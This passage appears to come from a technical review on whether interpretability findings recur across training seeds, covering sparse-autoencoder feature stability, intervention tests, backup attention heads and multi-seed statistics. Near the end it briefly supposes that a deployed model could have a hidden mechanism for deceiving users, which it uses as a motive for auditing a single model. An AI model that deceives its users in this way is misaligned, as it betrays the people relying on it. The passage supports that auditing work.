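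To test the theory, they trained SAEs of nine widths on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a counterpart in all five wider SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. This compares widths rather than seeds, but it suggests that most of the features a narrow SAE finds don't depend on its particular width. Common features were more likely to persist across widths, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that the rarest features were the least likely to be shared.

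### Different axes for the same plane

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can find different features. Gerasimov and colleagues favour an explanation called basis ambiguity, in which the SAEs cover the same region of activation space with different sets of directions.

Suppose part of the activation lies in a plane and is equally likely to point in any direction there. SAE coefficients cannot be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to cover the plane. An SAE trained from one seed might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and an SAE trained from another seed might learn directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both sets can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly. An activation of length 1 at 0° needs one feature in the first SAE and two in the second, at 60° and 300°, all with coefficients of 1. The second SAE needs fewer features for some other activations, so neither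 set is better overall.

The closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no feature counts as reappearing under the 0.7 rule, although both SAEs have captured the same plane. If the activations were concentrated at 0°, 120° and 240° instead, the first set would represent them more sparsely, and training would tend to favour it.

A real unstable feature must belong to a region with more than two dimensions, because accidental matches become rare only in higher dimensions. In a plane, if the three axes were rotated by a random angle in the second seed, a feature would still have a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 about three quarters of the time.

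Gerasimov and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They spread 80 features across the whole space and confined the other 20 to one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspace covered by these in-plane features was still more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

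For GPT-2, they tested whether the unstable features of different SAEs occupy the same region. They found the $r$ main directions of the unstable features in SAE $a$ and measured how much of the unstable features in SAE $s$ lay within the space those directions span:

$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a\to s)}(r)=\frac{\|P_a(r)\,X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}.$$

Here the columns of $X_s$ are the unstable decoder directions of SAE $s$, and $P_a(r)$ projects them onto the space from SAE $a$. The result was close to that for a space and features from the same SAE. But the unstable features effectively occupy about 60% of the dimensions, and a space that large would contain much of almost any set of directions.

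In a second test, more specific to unstable features, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise these features in one SAE from their directions, then applied it to another SAE. It performed almost as well there, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.73 for features that never reappeared. The region that unstable features occupy is therefore reproducible enough to identify, even though the individual features within it don't recur.

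### Could unstable features be artefacts?

Unstable features may instead be artefacts of SAE training, with no particular counterpart in the model. Their small effect when masked is consistent with this explanation, as is the influence of the SAE's design. One TopK SAE explained 90.2% of the variance in the activations, and 11.8% of its features were unstable. A JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, explained the same amount of variance in the same language model, but only 3.8% of its features were unstable. At least some of the instability therefore comes from the SAE.

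An SAE can reconstruct activations well without unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features that had reappeared most often. After brief tuning, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

A clear description is poor evidence that a feature is real. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that automatic explanations often score about as well for SAEs trained on models with random weights as for SAEs trained on trained models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Gerasimov and colleagues also saw high scores on an untrained GPT-2, although very few of the features were stable. So the clear meaning of Paulo and Belrose's court-citation feature does not show that Pythia uses it.

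However, a classifier trained on one SAE can recognise unstable features in another, so these features are not pure noise. Too little training does not fully explain them either. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. When they tuned the SAE built from pooled features, some of its features moved towards directions that reappeared less often, which they take as a sign that such directions help with reconstruction.

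The two explanations are partly compatible. The exact direction of an unstable feature may be an artefact while the region it helps to cover is a real property of the model's activations. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have shown that basis ambiguity can produce instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature. Until someone can tell which features are unstable for this reason, interpreting the region as a whole is safer than assigning a role to each unstable feature.

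### SAEs trained on different models

All these SAE comparisons keep the language model fixed. If researchers retrain the model too, they can no longer compare SAE directions directly because of the rotation symmetry described earlier. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing when neurons were active.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) took nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds and applied an SAE trained on one model to the activations of the others. McCann measured reconstruction by explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation. Mean explained variance was negative from the second block onward. McCann summarised the work in a post called *Features of SAEs are universal*.

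McCann then found the rotation $R$ that best aligned the two models' activations on the same text,

$$R=\arg\min_{O^\top O=I}\|A_NO-A_0\|_F,$$

where the rows of $A_0$ and $A_N$ are the two models' activations for each token. After this rotation, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The post concludes that SAE features are universal "up to an unknown random rotation".

The failure without alignment is convincing, but the recovery is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. For a smaller model trained to match brackets, McCann also gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE's explained variance on this noise was 0.94 to 0.98, almost as high as on another model's activations after rotation. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well when only the mean and covariance match, whether or not individual features have the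 same role.

A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. After rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activations in two Pythia models was 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, compared with almost zero before. Between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation recovers a real correspondence, but the features fall well short of universal, because even a correlation of 0.44 leaves about 80% of the variance in a feature's activation unexplained.

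Another result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and compared their decoder directions without any rotation. In most layers, the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. If the models had the same features in randomly rotated coordinates, the best of 4,096 candidates in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.18. The match is even closer than expected from two SAEs trained on the same model.

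The high cosines may be left over from initialisation, as Paulo and Belrose suspected for Gemma Scope. This would happen if the SAEs shared their starting weights and changed little in training. The paper does not give the starting weights, but the SAEs trained on 65,536 distinct tokens, compared with a billion for those of Gerasimov and colleagues. Repeating the analysis with a different seed for each SAE would settle the question.

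The evidence also doesn't show that the rotation is uniformly random. McCann reports that $R$ is as far from the identity matrix as a random rotation would be, and that its eigenvalues (numbers that summarise its rotation angles) have the expected distribution. But shifting every coordinate by one position and moving the last to the first would pass both tests without being random. McCann separately ruled out $R$ being close to any reordering of the coordinates, but other structured rotations remain possible.

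There is also no general reason to expect two runs to differ only by a rotation. A rotation preserves all distances between activations, but Shi and colleagues prove for a simple linear autoencoder that the training procedure determines whether those distances agree across runs. Fitting $R$ on one set of texts and measuring the features' correlations on another would show how much of the correspondence holds on new texts.

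## Testing by intervention whether matched components do the same job

Two components can have very similar signatures and still do different jobs. Li built an extreme case by copying a sparse autoencoder and reassigning its encoder rows and biases among the features while leaving every decoder direction in place. Each feature in the copy points in the same direction as its original but is active on different parts of an image. Li tested 640 such pairs in each setting and found none in which removing the original and removing its copy had nearly the same effect on the vision model's output.

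A stricter criterion for a match is that removing either component should change its network's output in nearly the same way. Testing this takes more computation than comparing signatures, because the researcher has to rerun the rest of the network for every removal.

### Comparing two removals

Li used this criterion to compare SAEs trained from different seeds on one fixed vision encoder, a network that cuts an image into patches and returns a vector for each. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each, and used Hungarian matching on the decoder directions to find each feature's partner in the other four SAEs. This gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting.

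To remove a feature, Li subtracted its contribution from every patch's vector at one layer and ran the later layers on what remained. Let $\delta$ be the change in the encoder's output after removing the first feature, and $\delta'$ the change after removing its partner instead. The output error is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2},$$

where the sums run over 500 images that neither SAE saw in training. Li's bound of 0.25 means that a pair passes only if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. If removing the partner has the same effect at half the strength, the error is $0.5^2=0.25$ and the pair just passes. A partner whose removal has no effect gives an error of 1.

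| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Strong matches | Strong matches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 |

A strong match is a pair whose decoder directions and encoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7. No other pair passed the intervention test in these settings, nor did any of Li's shuffled pairs. But 41% of the strong matches failed at layer 6 of DINOv2, so similar directions were far from sufficient.

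Li designed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Each setting in the table changes one thing from that setup. Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP barely changed the pass rate. Halving the number of features raised it to 70%, and moving to layer 6 cut it to 12%. The SAEs at layer 6 also had many more features active at once, so the layer itself may not have caused the drop.

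Fewer features pass if they must pass with their partners in all four other SAEs. Of the 640 features sampled in each of the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 did so, respectively.

Some pairs may have failed because the first feature's role was split across several features in the second SAE. Li tested this by replacing the single partner with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, fitted to reproduce the first feature's contribution. The number of passes rose only to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. Among pairs that were not strong matches, at most 11 failures became passes in any setting. Most of the failing features therefore had no equivalent in the second SAE, even as a combination of its features.

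### Why a close direction is not enough

A simple calculation at the edited layer explains most of the failures. Suppose the first feature has coefficient $z_t$ on patch $t$ and direction $d$ of length 1, and its partner has $z'_t$ and $d'$. The squared difference between what they add to the layer is

$$\sum_t\|z'_td'-z_td\|^2=\sum_t z_t'^2+\sum_t z_t^2-2\,(d\cdot d')\sum_t z_tz'_t.$$

Dividing by $\sum_t z_t^2$, the squared size of the first feature's contribution, gives the layer error

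$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

Here $c=d\cdot d'$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of coefficients, and $r$ is the norm of the partner's list divided by the norm of the first feature's list. The error is small only if the features point the same way, are active on the same patches and are about equally strong.

For example, let $c=0.98$. The first feature has coefficients (2, 2, 0) on three patches and its partner has (0, 2, 2). Both lists have Euclidean length $\sqrt{8}$, so $r=1$ and $\rho=4/8=0.5$. The layer error is $1+1-2(0.98)(0.5)=1.02$, slightly worse than the error of 1 from a partner that added nothing.

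The formula also shows that the usual threshold for a recurring feature, a direction cosine of 0.7, is lenient. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-c^2\rho^2$. An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if both features are active on exactly the same patches. Reappearance rates based on this threshold can count features as recurring even though removing them would have quite different effects.

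Li found that the layer error predicts the result of the output test well. A rule that classified pairs by whether their layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for 34, 23 and 34 of the 2,560 pairs. A rule that used only the direction cosines, with thresholds of 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder, was wrong for 57, 66 and 86. Li added the layer rule after scoring the main comparisons, which could have made it look better than it is, but it still outperformed the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features. The layer rule is also much faster than running the later layers, taking about 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6 of DINOv2 instead of 1.08.

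The rule can still miss a real difference. One pair at layer 11 of DINOv2 had a layer error of 0.178 on 250 new images but an output error of 0.451. Most of the increase came from the encoder's one remaining block, which more than doubled the error to 0.408 before the final normalisation.

All these comparisons keep the encoder fixed. When the network is retrained, the criterion works only if the outputs mean the same thing in both runs. Next-word probabilities and class scores do, but DINOv2's output vectors may not, because retraining could rotate them. The rest of the network also differs between runs, so two components with the same role could have different effects when removed.

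### Swapping activations between inputs

Removing a component shows how much depends on it, but not what information it carries. Interchange interventions test for that information by replacing a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such experiments, illustrates them with the prompts "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". If copying one component's activation from the Italy prompt into the Spain prompt changed the answer from Madrid to Rome, that component would carry the information that decides between the two answers.

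He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used these swaps to compare networks that perform equally well. They first trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of 1s. All 30 reached perfect accuracy. To test whether a set $S$ of hidden units carries the running answer, the researchers did the following:

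1. They ran the network on a three-digit "base" sequence, such as 100.
2. They ran it separately on a "donor" sequence, such as 110.
3. They gave the units in $S$ their donor values and left the other units at their base values.
4. They let the network continue with three more digits, such as 010.
5. They counted the swap as a success if the answer was correct for the donor sequence and the new digits together. Here 110010 has three 1s, so the answer should be "odd", whereas 100010 has two.

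The success rate $\mu_S$ is the average over all 512 combinations of base, donor and continuation. The size of the smallest sufficient set is

$$M_\tau=\min\{|S|:\mu_S>\tau\},$$

the smallest number of units whose swap succeeds more often than a chosen threshold $\tau$. With $\tau=0.9$, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

The 0.9 success threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because the base and donor sequences call for the same answer in half the combinations. Swapping nothing would therefore succeed about half the time, and reaching 0.9 requires the swap to change the answer in only about 80% of the cases where it should. The result still shows that the networks spread the same information over different numbers of units. One-to-one matching would work poorly here, as it does with other split roles.

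### Which heads carry the answer in each GPT-2 seed

He and colleagues then studied five copies of GPT-2 small that Stanford researchers had trained with the same recipe but different seeds. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. In the donor prompt, Mary is the repeated name and the answer is John. He and colleagues replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last word with the same heads' outputs on the donor prompt, and counted a success if the model then preferred the donor's answer. The two prompts always have different answers, so a swap that doesn't affect the model's output almost always counts as a failure.

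For each model, they tested every subset of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and all 10,296 pairs, which rules out a smaller sufficient set elsewhere in the model. In every seed, exactly one pair succeeded more than 90% of the time. The table numbers layers and heads from 0.

| Seed | Sufficient pair | Success of the pair | Success of the best single head | Success of the best three heads |
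|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Layer 8 head 4, layer 10 head 10 | 0.963 | 0.423 | 0.997 |
| 49 | Layer 8 head 0, layer 10 head 7 | 0.907 | 0.375 | 0.992 |
| 81 | Layer 8 head 7, layer 10 head 5 | 0.975 | 0.477 | 0.999 |
| 343 | Layer 8 head 6, layer 10 head 0 | 0.905 | 0.314 | 0.990 |
| 777 | Layer 8 head 7, layer 9 head 0 | 0.956 | 0.290 | 0.997 |

All five pairs have one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10. If each pair were drawn at random from layers 7 to 10, about a quarter of pairs would fit this pattern, and all five would fit about once in 900 times. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the calculation tests a pattern already visible in the table.

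The head numbers within a layer look arbitrary, as expected from permutation symmetry. Head 7 of layer 8 appears twice, but five random draws from 12 heads would include at least one repeat 62% of the time.

These models therefore give some of the clearest evidence that a causal role returns at a similar depth under a new index. However, the role is broad, since the two heads together determine which name the model prefers. Earlier work on OpenAI's own GPT-2 small found that some heads in layers 7 and 8 steer later heads away from the repeated name, while "name-mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the remaining name to the output. The pairs in the table would fit that division of labour, but swapping both heads at once does not test whether each head does its separate part.

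OpenAI's model needed three heads, two in layer 8 and one in layer 7, to pass 0.9, and its best pair succeeded only 47% of the time. OpenAI also used a different training recipe, so this large difference cannot be attributed to the seed alone.

### How a threshold can exaggerate differences

At a threshold of 0.9, all five seeds need two heads. At 0.95 the seeds seem to differ, because seeds 49 and 343 need three heads while the others still need two. At 0.98 all five would need three, because no pair reaches that level and the best three heads exceed it in every seed.

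The models are the same under each of these descriptions. The size of a smallest set is a whole number, so it jumps when the success rate of the best small set crosses the threshold, however slightly. The pairs' success rates span only seven percentage points, from 0.905 to 0.975. A threshold in that range makes a modest difference in success rate look like a difference in the number of parts.

The same jump can happen within one run. He and colleagues followed seed 21 through the second half of training, when its task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

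| Training steps | 200,000 | 250,000 | 300,000 | 350,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the best pair | 0.958 | 0.937 | 0.944 | 0.940 | 0.963 |
| Smallest set at a threshold of 0.95 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Comparing the checkpoint at 300,000 steps with the final checkpoint from the same run would show the same "difference in mechanism" as comparing seeds 49 and 21.

Sampling error adds to the problem. With 2,048 pairs of prompts, a success rate near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.006, so even the claim that two heads are enough in seeds 49 and 343 might not hold for a fresh set of prompts. He and colleagues show that the number of swaps needed to establish such a claim grows as the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold. They needed a median of 391 swaps, drawn from their own fixed set of prompts, for seed 81, where the gap is 0.075, and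 72,728 for seed 343, where it is 0.005. Judging whether a set is sufficient from its success rate in a sample is unreliable this close to the threshold. When the best set fell half a percentage point short, a test on 100 prompts wrongly declared some set sufficient 38% of the time.

Reporting the best success rate for each number of components, as in the table of heads, avoids the jump. It also shows that in every seed, one head is not enough, two are nearly enough, and a third adds little.

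Components that look different may also be interchangeable in their effects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) replaced a model's internal state on inputs from one frequency band with its state on inputs from another. In models with at least 160 million weights, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both inputs came from the same band. Each swap was within a single model. To swap states between models from different runs, a researcher would first have to align their activation spaces.

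### Backup components

Ablating a component that does an important job can leave the output almost unchanged, because other components compensate. In GPT-2 small, three name-mover heads help to write the correct name in the Mary and John task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's margin, which is its score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Removing all three heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight documented backup heads took over much of the work, and their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

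If run A has strong backups for a role and run B has none, removing the main head will do little in A and a lot in B, even though the two heads do the same thing. A researcher could mistake this difference in redundancy for a difference in role. Compensation is usually incomplete, which reduces this risk. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for many later-layer heads in Pythia-1B, but removing those heads still had a small, noticeable effect.

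The remedy is to remove components together. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name-mover heads along with the backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. To find backups without knowing them in advance, they measured how much each head's importance grows once a chosen set $S$ is gone:

$$\text{growth}_u=\mathcal E\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal E\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

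Here $z_M$ is the model's list of output scores with the components in $M$ removed, and $\mathcal E$ measures the size of a change in those scores. Growth is zero for a head that matters equally with and without $S$, however important it is, and positive for a backup.

Ranking heads by growth placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that methods that examine only the intact model can fail completely, because a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head until something else breaks. But when they removed different sets of three heads that did similar damage, ranking by growth succeeded only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

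Holding the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model prevented them from compensating when the name-mover heads were removed. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead. The top-ranked heads were therefore responsible for much of the compensation.

The four seeds in these experiments determined the choice of prompts, while the model stayed fixed. Repeating the procedure on the five retrained copies of GPT-2 would show whether backups recur along with the heads they support. The swaps by He and colleagues already treat heads as sets, which is necessary because no single head changed the answer more than 48% of the time in any seed.

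Researchers disagree about what backups are. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the compensation for the name-mover heads to two heads that normally lower the score of the predicted name, and lower it less when the name-mover heads are removed. It found that the backup heads instead raise the score of the name they attend to. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in general comes from "counterweights" that already oppose the main component in the intact model, so removing that component only releases them.

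Their evidence comes from changing a component's signal gradually instead of deleting it. They write the strength of the signal as

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where $v$ is the value they give the component, $m$ is the midpoint between its normal activations on two prompts with opposite answers, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on the current one. At $\lambda=1$ the component is untouched, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the answers, and at −1 it has its value for the opposite answer. If backups switched on only after a failure, their contribution would stay flat and then rise. Instead, for 68 of the 81 downstream components in four language models, it changed roughly in a straight line. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

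The straight line is convincing for the true-or-false task they studied, but that is only one task, with a one-word answer. Gong and colleagues' results are partly consistent with it, because the documented backups were already contributing to the margin before anything was removed. Removing components together is useful under either account.

The work on $\lambda$ also shows a problem with comparing ablations across runs. Suppose a component has activation 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones in run A, while its counterpart in run B has activations 1 and −1. The two carry the same signal, and later biases can absorb the constant difference of 2. On a true statement, setting the component to zero gives $\lambda=-2$ in run A but $\lambda=0$ in run B. This shifts the signal three times as far in run A, so the component there could seem three times as important. Replacing the activation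 with the one from a false statement gives $\lambda=-1$ in both runs and makes the effects comparable.

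## What one run shows and how many runs a claim needs

Interventions on one trained network can show that a component has a particular role, but not how often the same training procedure would produce that role. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the "artifact", a single set of trained weights, from the "procedure" that created it, which includes the architecture, the training data, the loss and the way of drawing the starting weights. One run is enough to test a claim about an artifact, such as "removing head 3 stops this network from closing brackets", but a claim about a procedure, such as "networks trained this way develop a head for closing brackets", needs more than one.

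### Claims about one network

Researchers can test a claim about one network as thoroughly as they can afford, by intervening more often. He and colleagues did this for seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. Before each test they registered a claim about the model's circuits and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, 89% of them within the predicted range. Certifying means using a rule that would accept a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$. Any rule that is sure to accept the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

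$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions, where $D^*$ is the information each intervention gives against the most similar network for which the claim would be false. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $D^*=0.01$, that is about 300.

The analysis can have its own random seed, so it also needs repeating on the same network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a common method of finding circuits can return substantially different ones on the same model and data. Its own method was much more consistent. Over 40 repeats on each of 100 image classes, two circuits for the same class shared on average 97% of the components that appeared in either.

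For a claim about the recipe, though, a million interventions on one network still amount to a single observation.

### The arithmetic of recurrence

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all runs of a recipe develop a role. The probability that $n$ independent runs all develop it is $p^n$. If all $n$ do, the one-sided 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which such a result would have a probability of only 5%:

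$$p^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Independent runs | Lower bound if every run has the role | Lower bound if one run lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Five runs are just enough to conclude that most runs develop the role, provided all five do. Showing that at least 95% of runs develop it takes 59 runs with no exceptions, or 93 with one.

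The run in which a researcher discovered the role should not count toward the sample size $n$, because someone who searches one network for anything interpretable can easily find a role that only 1% of networks develop. If a researcher discovers the role in one seed and confirms it in nine new ones, $n$ is 9.

Errors in the test also weaken the bound. Suppose a test reports the role in all nine new runs, but would also report it in 20% of networks that lack it. The bound of 0.72 is then a bound on the rate of positive results. If the test never misses a real case, the bound on the role's frequency is (0.72 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.65. Both bounds apply only to the recipe that produced the runs.

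### Designing a sweep

A sound multi-seed sweep has six steps:

1. Give the starting weights, the data order and the split between training and test data separate seeds.
2. Define the role, with its thresholds, on a few runs that will not count towards the result.
3. Train new runs and match their components by a rule chosen in advance.
4. Repeat the matching on a chance baseline, with several random draws.
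5. Intervene on the matched components in every run.
6. Report how many runs have the role, and describe the runs that lack it.

The first step is to check what the seed controls in the code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the starting weights but was not passed to the program that shuffled the data, so all three runs saw the data in the same order. Anthony's seeds had the opposite problem, since they changed the data split along with the weights.

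A crossed design can separate two sources of randomness. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used one, training a model with every pairing of several sets of starting weights for its final layer and several data orders. If a role keeps its index whenever the starting weights are the same, whatever the data order, the starting weights probably determine where it forms. But a grid of eight sets of weights and eight orders doesn't count as 64 independent runs for the frequency bound, because it has only eight independent sets of starting weights. Drawing everything afresh for each run is a better way to estimate how often a role occurs. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also recommends this for performance estimates.

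The sources of randomness that seeds control do not contribute independently to the variation between training runs. *The FID Lottery* (2026) varied three of these sources in an image generator. The standard deviation of an image-quality score was 0.294 when only the starting weights changed, 0.221 when only the data order changed, and 0.336 when only the noise added in training changed. Independent contributions would combine to give 0.50, but changing all three gave 0.438. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that once training was long enough, any one source produced as much variation as all of them together.

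*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models, with standard deviations in loss of 0.0076 for starting weights, 0.0072 for data order and 0.0082 for both. Each figure comes from only five models, so the differences between the figures could easily be due to chance. The usual explanation for the overlap is that training amplifies small differences, so any one source can make a run diverge. These studies measured scores, so roles may not depend on the three sources in the same proportions.

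Retraining with every seed fixed is also useful. *The FID Lottery* did this 24 times to isolate the effect of rounding differences between parallel processors. If a role disappears in some of these repeats, its absence from a run with a different seed may not be due to the seed.

The chance baseline needs several random draws because a single one can mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared removing selected attention heads with removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, the score on a test of continuing repeated text rose from 4% to 36% after the first random removal. Eight further random removals gave an average of 8%, with a range from 0.65% to 28%. In OLMo 1B, the first draw was typical.

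### Why pairs of runs are not separate observations

Five runs form ten pairs, but the ten comparisons are not independent, because each run appears in four of them. Suppose four runs have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the fifth has a similarity of only 0.5 to each of them. Four of the ten comparisons are then low because of one unusual run.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the similarity between runs $i$ and $j$ be

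$$s_{ij}=\mu+u_i+u_j,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $u_i$ measures how typical run $i$ is, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average over all pairs has variance $4\sigma^2/n$. Treating the pairs as independent gives $4\sigma^2/(n(n-1))$, which is too small by a factor of $n-1$. The standard error is therefore half what it should be with five runs, and a seventh of what it should be with 50. Random variation specific to each pair would make the error less severe.

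Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare people's brain activity. In *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood*, 67 participants formed 2,211 pairs, and the statistical model included a term for each participant. *Individuals who see the good in the bad engage distinctive default network* describes another remedy, resampling whole participants with replacement and ignoring any pair that compares a participant with a copy of themselves. With the five runs above, about a third of the samples would leave out the unusual run and have an average similarity of 0.9. The resulting interval would be wide, correctly reflecting how much the conclusion depends on one run.

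If the measurement also depends on a limited set of test items, the researcher should resample those too. Sellam and colleagues' "Multi-Bootstrap" resamples seeds and test items together. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in the language model BERT. One method briefly continued training on text with swapped pronouns, and the other used such text from the beginning. The second seemed to reduce bias more, but the p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the test items, and 0.132 when they resampled both, so the evidence for a difference was weak.

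### Two outcomes behind one average

An average over runs can describe a network that training never produces. In the smallest Pythia model, for example, the strongest previous-token head tends to form in layer 3 or layer 4, so averaging its layer number across runs could give 3.5, which does not correspond to any layer.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such splits in performance. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds, then trained each copy further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies formed two clusters. One scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam because its answers were not in a valid format. The other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With 5% questions, nearly all copies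 failed, and above 20%, all scored around the guessing level or better.

The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create them. As the share of questions rose, the average improved partly because more runs joined the successful cluster. Averages could also mislead in a study of roles. If half the runs have a strong specialist and half have none, the average strength suggests a weak specialist in every run. Reporting how often the role occurs separately from how strong it is where it occurs avoids this.

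A small sweep may miss the runs that lack a particular role. If 20% of runs lack it, about a third of five-run sweeps will include none of them.

### MultiBERTs and PolyPythias

Few research groups can train dozens of language models, so public collections of retrained models are valuable. MultiBERTs, the best-known early example, contains 25 copies of BERT trained with different starting weights and data orders. It shows how unrepresentative one run can be. On a test of which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy was about 63% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. But the correlation between the models' gender bias and the actual proportions of men and women in different occupations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that range came from the classifiers trained on top of BERT, but much of it came from BERT's own seed.

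PolyPythias extends the approach to models that predict the next token. Its 45 new runs and the five original Pythia models give ten seeds at each of five sizes. A role that appeared in all ten runs at one size would have a lower bound of 0.74.

van der Wal and colleagues found that much of training was stable. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations. The probes improved at similar times in every seed, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 143,000. Like whole-layer comparisons, stable probes are compatible with different divisions of labour.

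In two of the ten runs of the 410-million-weight model, seeds 3 and 4, the loss rose suddenly during training and the final accuracy was unusually low. At that rate, anyone who trained the model only once would have a one-in-five chance of studying such a run. With only ten runs, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

To see when the outliers diverged, the researchers summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The other runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers left this sequence well before their scores fell, and later returned to an earlier state. States defined on the 31-, 70- or 160-million-weight models also accounted for at least 96% of the variation in final performance among the ten largest models. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because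 the regression used counts of five states to fit only ten runs, and the two outliers supplied much of the variation. The regression also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much computation.

### Whether findings need to generalise

Some interpretability research needs only one training run. A company that wants to know whether its deployed model has a hidden mechanism for deceiving users needs facts about that model's weights, so what another seed would have produced is irrelevant. Trott calls such research idiographic, meaning that it describes individual cases, and accepts that it need not generalise, but argues that interpretability mostly aims to be nomothetic, meaning that it looks for general laws.

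Automation could strengthen the case for studying models one at a time. If a tool can find the circuits in any new model with little effort, researchers have less need to predict them from earlier models. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models alike, at least to make sense of thousands of separate results. That is a good reason to want general findings, but it does not show that an audit of one model depends on them.

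A more practical difficulty is that the tool has to generalise, because its developers can test it only on networks where they already know the answer and then rely on it for others. A tool that finds a role in one run could miss the same role in another, for instance because backup components hide the effect of removing the component that performs it. Testing the tool on several seeds would reveal this, which makes the test useful even to researchers who don't need to know how often the role occurs.

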